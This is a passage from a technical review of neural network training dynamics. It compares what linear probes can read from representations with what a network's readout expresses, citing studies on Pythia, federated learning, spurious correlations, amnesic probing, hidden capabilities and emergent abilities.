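The product Δh·Δd can account for the whole change in the margin. Suppose that early in training a plural subject has h = (1, 0), a singular one has h = (−1, 0), and d = (0, 0). Later the representations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and d = (0, 1). The plural margin has risen from 0 to 1, but Δh·d and h·Δd are both zero. A probe could recover grammatical number from the early representations, but applying the later readout to them would give a margin of zero for both subjects.

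The update rule suggests why a readout takes time to catch up. When "are" is the correct next word, a step of gradient descent moves its row by η(1 − p)h, where η is the readout's learning rate and p is the probability of "are". At the very start, all the probabilities are close to zero. One plural and one singular example that are otherwise alike therefore move d by about

η(h_plural − h_singular) = 2ηsu.

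So u·d grows faster if the learning rate is higher, h separates the two groups more widely, or the words occur more often. This is only a rough guide, because Pythia's optimiser, AdamW, rescales the steps. The same training step also moves h towards the correct word's row, so the representation and the readout adapt to each other.

### Reading early representations with later readouts

A readout swap isolates the term h·Δw by keeping h from one checkpoint and scoring it with the readout rows of another. He and colleagues give an example from Pythia-1B after 1,000 training steps. After "The keys to the cabinet", the network's own readout scores "is" higher than "are", but the readout from the end of training scores "are" higher. The representation is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rows.

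The researchers then compared a probe, the network's own readout and the best readout from the other intermediate checkpoints. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each on five tests that the probe could not pass at step 0.

| Model and test | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60 | 93 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
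| 6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43 | 95 | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| 6.9B, "himself" or "herself" | 60 | 63 | 48 | 48 | 90 |
| 1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56 | 100 | 22 | 39 | 55 |

In all four tests of subject-verb agreement, the probe was close to perfect at step 512, while the network's own readout was at chance or below. But for the choice between "himself" and "herself", the probe and the readout improved together. The probe's lead on the simpler agreement sentences appears at only one of the sampled checkpoints, and the readout's accuracy was already higher at the next one, step 1,000.

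If a slow readout had been the only obstacle, a later readout should have given the right answers from the step-512 representations, but none of the intermediate readouts did. So the representation must also have changed before the network could express number, as in the example where the product term accounts for the whole effect.

The 22% in the last row has a different explanation. The test has as many singular subjects as plural ones, so a network whose outputs contained no information about grammatical number would score about 50%. Reversing every answer would give 78%, so the outputs did contain information about number, but with the wrong sign.

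Later readouts helped more with ordinary next-token prediction. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered Pythia-1B's average loss on step-256 representations by 1.50 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). At step 512, the gain was 0.15 nats. But English made up 2.3% of the test tokens, compared with about 97% of Pythia's training text. For English at step 256, the best swap lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73. Most of the average gain came from languages that are rare in Pythia's training text. The rows for their tokens were trained on fewer examples, although unfamiliar scripts and the way the tokeniser splits words could also matter.

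Swaps can mislead because the two checkpoints may use different coordinates. If all the representations and readout rows rotated together between checkpoints, no score would change, but a swap would combine vectors from mismatched spaces. He and colleagues therefore repeated some swaps after rotating the later readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible.

On Pythia-1B's step-1,000 representations, the network's own readout chose the right verb 80.0% of the time and the final readout 92.5%, but after the rotation the final readout scored only 56.6%. Its advantage depended on how its coordinates happened to line up with the early representation, so the swap doesn't show that the network had learned agreement by step 1,000 and lacked only better rows for "is" and "are". The next-token result is more robust, since in a smaller, mostly English and Russian sample, the rotation did not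 change which readout was best for the representations from steps 256 and 512.

### When the readout takes shape

To follow the readout itself, He and colleagues developed parameter-trajectory crosscoding. At each of 32 checkpoints, it approximates every token's row as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Each direction keeps its identity throughout training but can rotate, grow or shrink.

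The researchers combined six measures of change in these directions into one score and looked for a period in which all six were high. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training). Randomly shifting the measures in time rarely produced such a strong peak (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). OLMo-2-7B's score peaked 1% to 3% of the way through its main training phase, but the peak was not clearly above chance (p = 0.12).

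Other measures also show the readouts changing early. When measured without the dictionary, the largest change in Pythia's readouts came slightly sooner, by step 256 or 512. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares readouts with input embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. By step 50,000 of OLMo-7B's training, the readout's cosine similarity to its initial weights had fallen to about 0.38, compared with 0.75 for the input embedding.

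Broad word categories became readable from the rows at about the same time. He et al. probed Pythia-160M's readout for 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on members and non-members, so guessing scores 0.5. The median over categories rose from 0.499 at initialisation to 0.874 at the end of training, and 33 of the 35 categories made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. By step 1,000, every category scored higher than random sets of tokens with similar frequency and length.

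Some of the final accuracy came from recognising variants of the same word. When the researchers kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841 and nouns for relations stayed at chance throughout, but the early rise hardly changed.

The readout therefore reorganises at about the time Pythia begins to express number. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because other things change then too, such as the learning rate, which stops rising at step 1,430.

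### Training with a faster or slower readout

To test for a causal link, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens. Three runs differed only in the readout's learning rate, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the baseline. The probe in this experiment predicted which of four frequency classes, from common to rare, the next token belonged to. The researchers compared its predictions with the class of the network's highest-scoring token.

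| Readout learning rate | Median step at which readout features peaked | Validation loss at step 128, relative to baseline | Probe-output gap closed by step | Final validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25× | 128 | +0.88 | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| 1× (baseline) | 64 | 0 | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| 4× | 32 | −1.20 | 1,024 | 3.369 |

At steps 256 and 512, the gap was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. Swapping readouts between checkpoints gave similar results. In the slow run, the step-512 readout lowered the loss on step-256 representations by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after the rotation. In the fast run, each checkpoint had the lowest loss with its own readout.

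This is the most direct evidence that a slow readout can delay expression, because the researchers changed its speed and the gap changed with it. But they trained only one model per condition, and the feature peaks moved by just one checkpoint at a time. The readout contained about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its speed may matter less in larger models. A different readout also sends different gradients to the layers below, so the experiment also changed h.

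The frequency test puts the network's outputs at a disadvantage because it uses only the highest-scoring token. If "the" has a probability of 0.1 and thousands of rare words share 0.6, the highest-scoring token is common even though the next token is probably rare. Adding up the probabilities within each class would be fairer. The disadvantage matters less when comparing runs, since all of them were scored the same way.

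A fourth run halved the warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises, from 1,430 to 715 steps. Its readout features peaked at the same step as the baseline's. *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) removed the warmup entirely, and its measure of the readout peaked earlier. The results are compatible, since removing the warmup changes the first steps much more than halving it does.

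The final losses of all four runs were within 0.06 nats of each other, so the large early advantage of a fast readout had nearly disappeared. The runs stopped at step 4,769 of a schedule designed for 143,000 steps, when the learning rate was still close to its peak. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) reports a similarly small effect in a larger model, similar in design to Gemma 3 1B, where raising the learning rate of both the input embedding and the readout fivefold lowered the final loss only from 2.7567 to 2.7453.

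### Image classifiers with a failing last layer

A readout can also fail because of how the training data are divided. In federated averaging, several computers, called clients, train copies of one network on their own data, and a server repeatedly averages the weights. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026), a workshop paper, describes experiments with ten clients. In some runs every client had a similar mix of classes, while in others most of a client's images came from only a few classes. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network.

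| Mix of classes across clients | Own readout (%) | New linear probe (%) | Last layer retrained on 200 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 68.3 | 68.5 | 65.9 |
| Mildly uneven | 63.8 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| Uneven | 55.5 | 66.9 | 60.9 |
| Extremely uneven | 43.1 | 64.7 | 53.3 |

Native accuracy fell by 25 points between the even mix and the extremely uneven one, but probe accuracy fell by only 4. Under the extreme mix, the network labeled no cats or deer correctly. These networks had unusually few nonzero weights, but ordinary dense networks showed the same pattern, with 49.9% native accuracy and 65.8% probe accuracy under the extreme mix.

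The shortfall that remains after retraining probably comes more from the small retraining set than from damage in the earlier layers, which the paper gives as a partial cause. A probe fitted to the full training set came within 4 points of the evenly trained network, and retraining on 200 images made even a good last layer slightly worse.

The update rule suggests how the last layer could fail. If a client has no cat photographs, each of its images moves the "cat" row by −ηp h, where p is the probability the network gives to "cat". Dogs probably get a higher probability of "cat" than lorries do, so this client mostly lowers the "cat" score for images that look like animals. After averaging, h may still contain the cat features, but other classes may score higher. The "cat" row would then be too weak, although the paper describes the problem as misalignment.

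Its evidence for misalignment includes an experiment that combined two networks. The last layer of the evenly trained network scored 12.7% on the raw features of the extremely uneven one, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. After a linear map translated those features into the first network's coordinates, the same last layer scored 66.3%. A misaligned last layer can therefore score near chance even when the features are good.

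But two separately trained networks often use different coordinates even when both work well, so the low score shows a mismatch between the networks, not between the averaged network's features and its own readout. Researchers could test the alternative explanation, that some class scores are too low, by adding an adjustable constant to each of the ten scores and fitting only those constants on balanced images. If accuracy recovered, the directions were already adequate.

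The paper also finds, for each class, a small part of the network that is enough to recognise nearly all images of that class, including cats. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a subnetwork that labelled every image "cat" would also label all the cats correctly.

### When another feature outweighs the right one

A readout can also give a useful feature too little weight because another feature predicts the training labels well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the type of bird.

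A standard network reached 74.9% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. In a related experiment, replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the network had learned to recognise the birds. Its scores were roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If the bird adds 1 to the margin for the right class and a misleading background subtracts 2, the answer is wrong, and removing the background corrects it.

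Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features and trained a new last layer on images in which all four combinations were equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%. On CelebA, where networks use a person's gender as a cue for hair colour, the same method raised it from 46.9% to 88.3%.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied many of the features. But the same thing happened in networks trained from scratch on pairs of pictures. The upper picture showed a simple digit that always matched the label during training, and the lower one was harder to classify. When the two conflicted during testing, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A probe could still classify the lower picture well if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a lorry. So a network can fail to learn a feature well when an easier one is enough.

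More training on the same data would not necessarily correct such a readout. On Waterbirds images mixed in the same proportions as the training data, the new last layer lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%, so the old layer suited the training data better. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer did not help when the new data had the same group balance as the old. Their experiments suggested that retraining works by improving group balance rather than, as they had suspected, by undoing neural collapse.

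Retraining the last layer on balanced data does not always solve the problem either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that the retrained classifiers could still rely on spurious features.

### Finding the cause of a lag

The scores can help distinguish a readout that points in the wrong direction from one that gives a feature too little strength. In the model at the start of this section, the average margins for plural and singular subjects differ by 2s(u·d), provided that r is on average the same for both. If the averages differ in the right direction, the readout already responds to number, but something else outweighs it. The late modes in the two-layer linear network are weak in this way. If the averages are equal, the readout does not respond to number.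 If a probe can read the ingredients of an answer but not the answer itself, the missing step comes before the readout.

He and colleagues attribute the gap at step 512 to the signal's direction, but the 50% accuracy could also mean that the signal is too weak, because a network that always answered "is" would score exactly that. At step 1,000 in Pythia-1B, they removed eight directions that the final readout uses to choose between verb forms. This took away at most 1% of the length of h but lowered the accuracy of the network's own readout from 78% to 50%. A signal that small could easily be outweighed by a general preference for one verb.

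Some gaps remain at the end of training, when a slow start can no longer explain them. In sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", the final Pythia-6.9B gave the right verb form 75% of the time, while a probe was almost perfect. The best readout from an intermediate checkpoint reached only 79%. The network reached 91% on sentences such as "The author that the senators admire" with the same pairs of answers, so the answer words alone do not explain the difference. On the first type of sentence, the network never ranked the correct verb first in its whole vocabulary.

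## Can the network use what a probe can read?

A probe can show that a representation contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In the cats and dogs example, a probe can read the species perfectly from the first coordinate of h, but the network uses only the second. Deleting the first coordinate would leave all of the network's answers unchanged, while deleting the second would reduce every score to zero.

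Finding out what a network uses therefore requires intervening on the network itself. Lam-Muir used probes and found partial answers inside a small reasoning network to questions it still got wrong. Lam-Muir calls intervention the necessary next step, because neither behaviour nor a probe identifies the computation that training produced.

### Removing a property and watching the outputs

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turn this kind of deletion into a general test. They fit a linear probe for a property and remove the direction it found from every representation, much as in the experiments on the carry in binary addition, so that the probe gives every input the same score. Other directions may encode the same property, so they fit a new probe to the altered representations, remove its direction too, and repeat until a new probe is at most one percentage point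 more accurate than always guessing the most common label. If the network's predictions then get worse, it was probably using the property. Deleting any direction can do some harm, so they also delete the same number of random directions for comparison.

They applied the test to BERT's last layer. Before any deletion, BERT filled in a hidden word correctly 57% to 58% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
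|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 31.8 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 90.7 | 86.1 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

A probe can read parts of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT about equally well, but BERT's predictions depend heavily on part of speech and hardly at all on phrase boundaries. Removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy at predicting conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but its accuracy at predicting nouns only from 43% to 34%. In many of its errors, BERT predicted a content word in place of a grammatical one, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

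Although phrase boundaries had a small effect, removing them from the middle layers did more damage than removing them from the last one. BERT may therefore use them earlier and have little need for them by the time it chooses a word. The layer where a probe reads a property best can also differ from the layer where that property matters most. For hidden words, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again in layer 12, but a probe could read it accurately only towards the end of the network.

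The method works badly for properties that take up most of the representation. To remove the grammatical links between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete so much that random deletion did equal damage, and accuracy was 4.7% in both cases. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what is left. It may remove correlated features as well. To check for this, the researchers gave the network the true labels back and retrained its last step. For part of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, above the original 57%. The check makes recovery easier, because a label such as "conjunction" is a strong hint about the hidden word.

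These tests used a network that had finished training. Repeating the deletion at successive checkpoints could show when a network begins to use a property, which a probe's learning curve cannot show.

### Properties the task does not need

A network can also contain information that its task gives it no reason to learn. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence's main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of sentence pairs with mixed tenses.

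They then probed the networks for tense on other sentences, where guessing is right half the time. In a recurrent network that averaged its hidden states, the probe scored 82.9% after training on mixed tenses and 82.8% after training on past tense alone. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Most of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of text. When the vectors started at random instead, the same probe scored 63.8% after training on mixed tenses and 63.1% after training on past tense alone. Training on the task had contributed little of what the probe could read, and the amount barely depended on whether tense was useful for the task.

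Ravichander and colleagues found a similar result with an artificial task. They trained a network to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and inserted a c at random into half the strings. A probe could detect whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the answer. The probe did less well on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information through. An untrained recurrent network might also preserve some trace of the c, so this experiment is better evidence that irrelevant information survives than that training creates it.

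These probes had a hidden layer, and the networks used architectures older than the transformer. The argument doesn't depend on either detail, because training changes a representation only where doing so lowers the loss. A feature of the input that doesn't raise the loss can therefore stay readable indefinitely.

### Small blue circles

Deleting a direction reveals little about an ability that the outputs don't yet show. If the network doesn't use the direction, removing it changes nothing, even if the network would start using it a thousand training steps later. A better test is to strengthen or add a signal and see whether the network's later layers then produce the right result.

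*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A list of numbers describing the desired colour and size guides the process. The models were trained on 32-pixel-wide images of large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each kind. The researchers then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

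They followed its progress in what they call concept space, a map with one axis for each concept. A network's position on the map depends on how often its images have the right colour and how often they have the right size, as judged by a separate classifier. The map shows which of the two the network gets wrong, whereas an ordinary accuracy score counts an image as wrong if either is wrong.

The order of learning depended on what the researchers call the concept signal. If G turns the concept values z into an image, the signal of concept i is

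σ_i = |∂G(z)/∂z_i|,

or how much the image changes when that concept changes. Making red and blue more distinct sped up the learning of colour, and making the circles differ more in size sped up the learning of size. This resembles the linear theory, in which the strongest distinctions develop first.

When size had the stronger signal, the network first produced small red circles when asked for a small blue one. Its path across the map headed towards the corner for small red circles, then turned sharply towards small blue ones. Park and colleagues suspected that the network could already combine size and colour freely at the turn, but that ordinary requests did not yet make it do so.

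They tested this with two interventions at successive checkpoints. One added or subtracted the component of the network's activations that corresponded to a concept such as blue. The other, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the colour in the request, for example by changing its RGB values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). With ordinary requests, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either intervention, all five succeeded from about step 6,000, when the path turned.

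The researchers also ran a test like a readout swap, but at the input end. They took the fully trained version of the module that processes requests and inserted it into earlier checkpoints. In runs where the finished network could follow the ordinary request, the transplanted module began to work at about the same point in training as the interventions. The rest of the network could therefore already do its part by then, and later training mostly taught the network to translate the request into the right internal signals.

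This is stronger evidence of a hidden ability than a successful probe, because the network itself generates the circle. The interventions supply more "blue", but the network must still combine it with "small", which it had never done in training. The interventions failed before step 6,000, which shows that they could not simply force the right image out of an arbitrary checkpoint.

Calling the ability "hidden" may be too strong, because overprompting changes only the input, and someone who tried a range of requests would have found the ability without looking inside the network. The network may also have been responding to the ordinary request, but too weakly. If it drew a purplish circle that the classifier labelled red, a slightly stronger request could be enough to change the label. In a related experiment, the colour of the generated shapes shifted gradually from blue through purple to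 red as the researchers hid the colour word in more of the training prompts. Measuring the average colour at each checkpoint would show how much of the sudden change comes from the classifier's threshold.

The delay can outlast training. The researchers withheld images of women wearing hats from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and trained a model for 2 million steps. Ordinary requests for women in hats kept producing women without hats, but interventions on the model's activations began to produce women in hats near step 500,000. When the researchers instead withheld a combination of gender and smiling, the model learned to follow ordinary requests.

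Park and colleagues propose that generative models in general acquire abilities in this way, but note that their evidence comes mainly from simple artificial data. The concepts in that data are few and independent, while those in real data are often numerous and related.

### A component before the ability

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) provides related but weaker evidence on copying in public checkpoints of language models. After a random sequence such as "7 K 4 Q 7", a model can predict "K" by finding the earlier 7 and repeating what followed it. Two attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, can do this together. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before. A later head, the induction head, finds a position whose recorded token matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

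In Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, the previous-token head formed one public checkpoint before the induction head and the ability to copy, which appeared together. Two OLMo models showed the same order, as the researchers had predicted before testing. In one of them, the previous-token head had formed after 1 billion training tokens, when repeating a sequence still didn't help the model predict it. The ability to copy had appeared by the next public checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens.

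At that point, though, the model had only part of what copying requires. Strengthening the previous-token head would probably not have made the model copy, because no later head could use its output yet. In the circle experiment, by contrast, the interventions produced the complete behaviour. Finding a component early shows that learning is under way, but most of the learning is over by the time an intervention can produce the behaviour.

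### Recognising an answer without giving it

Finished language models give the best-known examples of information that outputs don't express. Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some score S ranks the possible answers to a question q. If Ω is the set of all pairs of one correct answer a and one incorrect answer b, then

K = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs in Ω).

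A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal activations gives a significantly higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities. The researchers tried three output-based scores: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

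One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine called the B58. The table shows some of the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
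| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. But it gives even the top-ranked answer a probability below one half, so it would have rejected all six if used to classify each answer separately as right or wrong.

The "True" score was the best of the three output scores in every comparison, so some knowledge that seems hidden when a model generates an answer appears when it judges one. The probe's remaining advantage is harder to interpret, because the researchers fitted the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions but used the output scores without any fitting. The definition compares the internal score with every possible output score, including one from a classifier fitted to several output probabilities at once.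 Adding that classifier would make the comparison fairer.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56% of the questions every sample was wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates by hand. In 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those with no correct sample, the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model assigned it a probability below 0.01. A random ranking would do as well only if there were about seven wrong candidates per question, and 1,000 samples on obscure facts probably contain many more.

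The added answers could still differ from the sampled ones in a way that raises their probe scores, such as by using a more formal version of a name. Adding wrong answers from the same source would test for this. These could be the correct answers to other questions of the same type.

The probe improved accuracy only slightly when the model had to propose the candidate answers itself. Average accuracy was 21.2% when the model chose the most probable token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose among 1,000 sampled answers. Adding the correct answer to the candidates raised this to 32.0%. The information in the activations is therefore useful to an outside program that selects answers. These results don't show whether the model's own later layers could use it to generate answers, but an intervention like the one on the image generator could test this.

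### When a gap depends on the test

A gap between what a probe can read and what the network does at the end of training can also come from the choice of test. In *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, small language models were trained on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which each invented noun always appeared with the same shape word while the colour and texture words varied. On the nouns from training, the probe scored 99.2% and the models preferred the correct shape word to a wrong one every time, so there was no gap when the test was a choice between two words. The models failed a test that used new nouns.

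Here too, the score depends on the alternatives. When the models had to rank the correct shape first among all the tokens in their vocabulary, more than 300, one run did so for 66% of the trained nouns and the others for none. They often ranked the wrong shape word first. The probe chose among ten shapes, so the fairest comparison would restrict the models to the same ten.

The models' failure on new nouns is weak evidence of whether they could use what they had learned. The test asked them to choose each new noun's shape over another, but they had never seen the noun with that shape. Even a learner that had grasped the general rule, that each noun has one fixed shape, could only guess. The models also had no trained vectors for the new nouns and processed all of them almost identically.

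A better test first gave the models one example sentence. The average rank of the correct shape then improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to repeat the shape they had just seen, whichever noun the question was about. This suggests that they had not learned the general rule, but the probe had never tested for that rule either.

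*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* shows how much a gap can depend on the details of an intervention. When the experimenters added a signal to one of nine sentences after the network's first layer (layer 0), the finished model, OLMo 3 32B, identified the right sentence in 89.6% of trials. Its accuracy was only 37.7% when they added a signal of the same relative strength at layer 6.

They chose the first setting partly because it gave the finished model its best score, so it is a poor guide to how well the model reports on its activations in general. The signal was also four times the size of a typical activation. Untrained networks can carry such a signal through many tokens of text. In three of them, a probe located an even stronger signal after 256 more tokens with 21.5% accuracy, compared with 10.9% when there was no signal.

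The model may later succeed without using the directions the probe found. Attention could carry several traces of the same signal to the end of the prompt, and the model might rely on one while the probe reads another. Deleting the probe's directions from the finished model would help settle this. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the probe's early success in reading those directions would not explain how the model later learned to answer.

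### Does readability predict later behaviour?

Defenders of probing can reply that information a network doesn't yet use may still show what it will learn next. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Across 45 pairs of language models, the models in a pair reached fixed accuracy levels on a set of tasks in a very similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Tasks that combined several skills usually came after the skills themselves. The researchers could also use representations derived from the tasks to predict how models would progress on held-out simple combined tasks, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation.

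This shows that internal representations contain information about the course of training. But the predictions are about whole tasks and could be based on how similar the tasks are to each other, so they don't show that the model will later give the answers a probe can already read.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested a more direct link. They took relations that a model already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced the answers with arbitrary animal names. If "crab" stands for Europe, the new answer for both Paris and Munich is "crab". They trained the model further on some of the places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the others. After learning the label for Paris, the model can label Munich correctly only by using something it already represents about both cities.

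Before this training, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's representations of the places. They used 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, relations that the probe read better also generalised better, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the number of answers, the number of training examples, how common the subjects were in text, and how well the model could state the original facts.

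The last of these is the most relevant here because it compares what a probe can read with the model's answers. Accuracy on the original facts predicted generalisation less well than the probe's score did, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 once Mehri and Schütze accounted for the probe's score. A model can therefore answer equally accurately about two relations that differ in how much further learning they support.

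The model's errors support the same conclusion. For example, a model that wrongly answers "zebra" for Munich has given the label for Asia. The researchers translated each wrong label back into the answer it stood for and credited whichever of several explanations had predicted that answer. The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The original model's top three answers received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The probe therefore predicts some mistakes on individual places but leaves most of them unexplained.

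Part of this success comes from how similar the two measurements are. A probe learns from labelled examples to sort places into groups, whatever the groups are called. Further training on animal names gives the model nearly the same problem. The correlation therefore suggests the model solves it much as a probe would, by attaching new outputs to distinctions that are already easy to read.

This result answers the objection that probes find only what they build themselves, since the model can use the same structure. But the model needed 20 passes through labelled examples to do so. The result shows that information a probe can read is a good basis for new training, not that the model could have used that information beforehand or that ordinary pretraining would eventually have led it to.

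The evidence is also correlational. Relations that are easy to read may share some other property that helps learning, such as closer links to many other facts. Researchers could check this with Elazar and colleagues' deletion procedure. Before the new training begins, they could remove the readable directions for a relation from one copy of the model and the same number of random directions from another, then compare how well the two copies generalise.

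## What can accuracy tell us, and what should be measured beside it?

Native accuracy describes a network's behaviour under one readout and one scoring rule. That is the right thing to measure for a system in use, because people who sort photographs with a classifier receive its answers, not its representations. When federated training left a network at 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a probe could reach 65%, but users could not benefit from that until someone replaced the last layer. Strict scoring can also be appropriate, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Because accuracy depends only on the answers, outsiders can compare models without seeing their weights.

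Accuracy is a limited guide to how much a network has learned. It depends on which labels the test uses. ResNet-50, for example, neared its final accuracy on superclasses after 6 epochs but took far longer to do so on individual classes. Accuracy can also make steady progress look sudden, and networks with very different representations can have the same accuracy.

### Jumps that come from the metric

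Researchers call an ability of language models emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and the small models' scores don't predict that it will appear. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these sudden improvements come mainly from the scoring rule.

The argument starts from the average loss per token, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose the loss halves from each model to the next, and the task requires a five-token answer. The probability that a token is correct is exp(−loss). If errors are independent, the probability that all five are correct is exp(−5 × loss).

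| Model | Loss per token | Correct tokens (%) | Fully correct answers (%) | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (smallest) | 1.6 | 20 | 0.03 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 45 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 67 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 82 | 37 | 0.9 |
| E (largest) | 0.1 | 90 | 61 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls most between models A and B, where the share of fully correct answers rises by less than two percentage points. Model A gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

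Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on multiplication and addition with the GPT-3 family of language models. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as model size increased, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance. The researchers also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that requires the model to give the correct option the highest probability.

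One of their criteria for a jump was demanding, as the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. It requires the range of scores to be about 100 times the typical difference between neighbouring models. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also finds that jumps remain after a change of metric on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

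### Jumps that survive a smooth score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most detailed reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They scored checkpoints of three language models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on twelve tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the pretraining loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

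For the exam questions, the probability of the correct option also stayed at chance until then, so the threshold built into accuracy can't explain the delay. The question format is an unlikely cause too, because performance on a similarly formatted reading test improved from the start.

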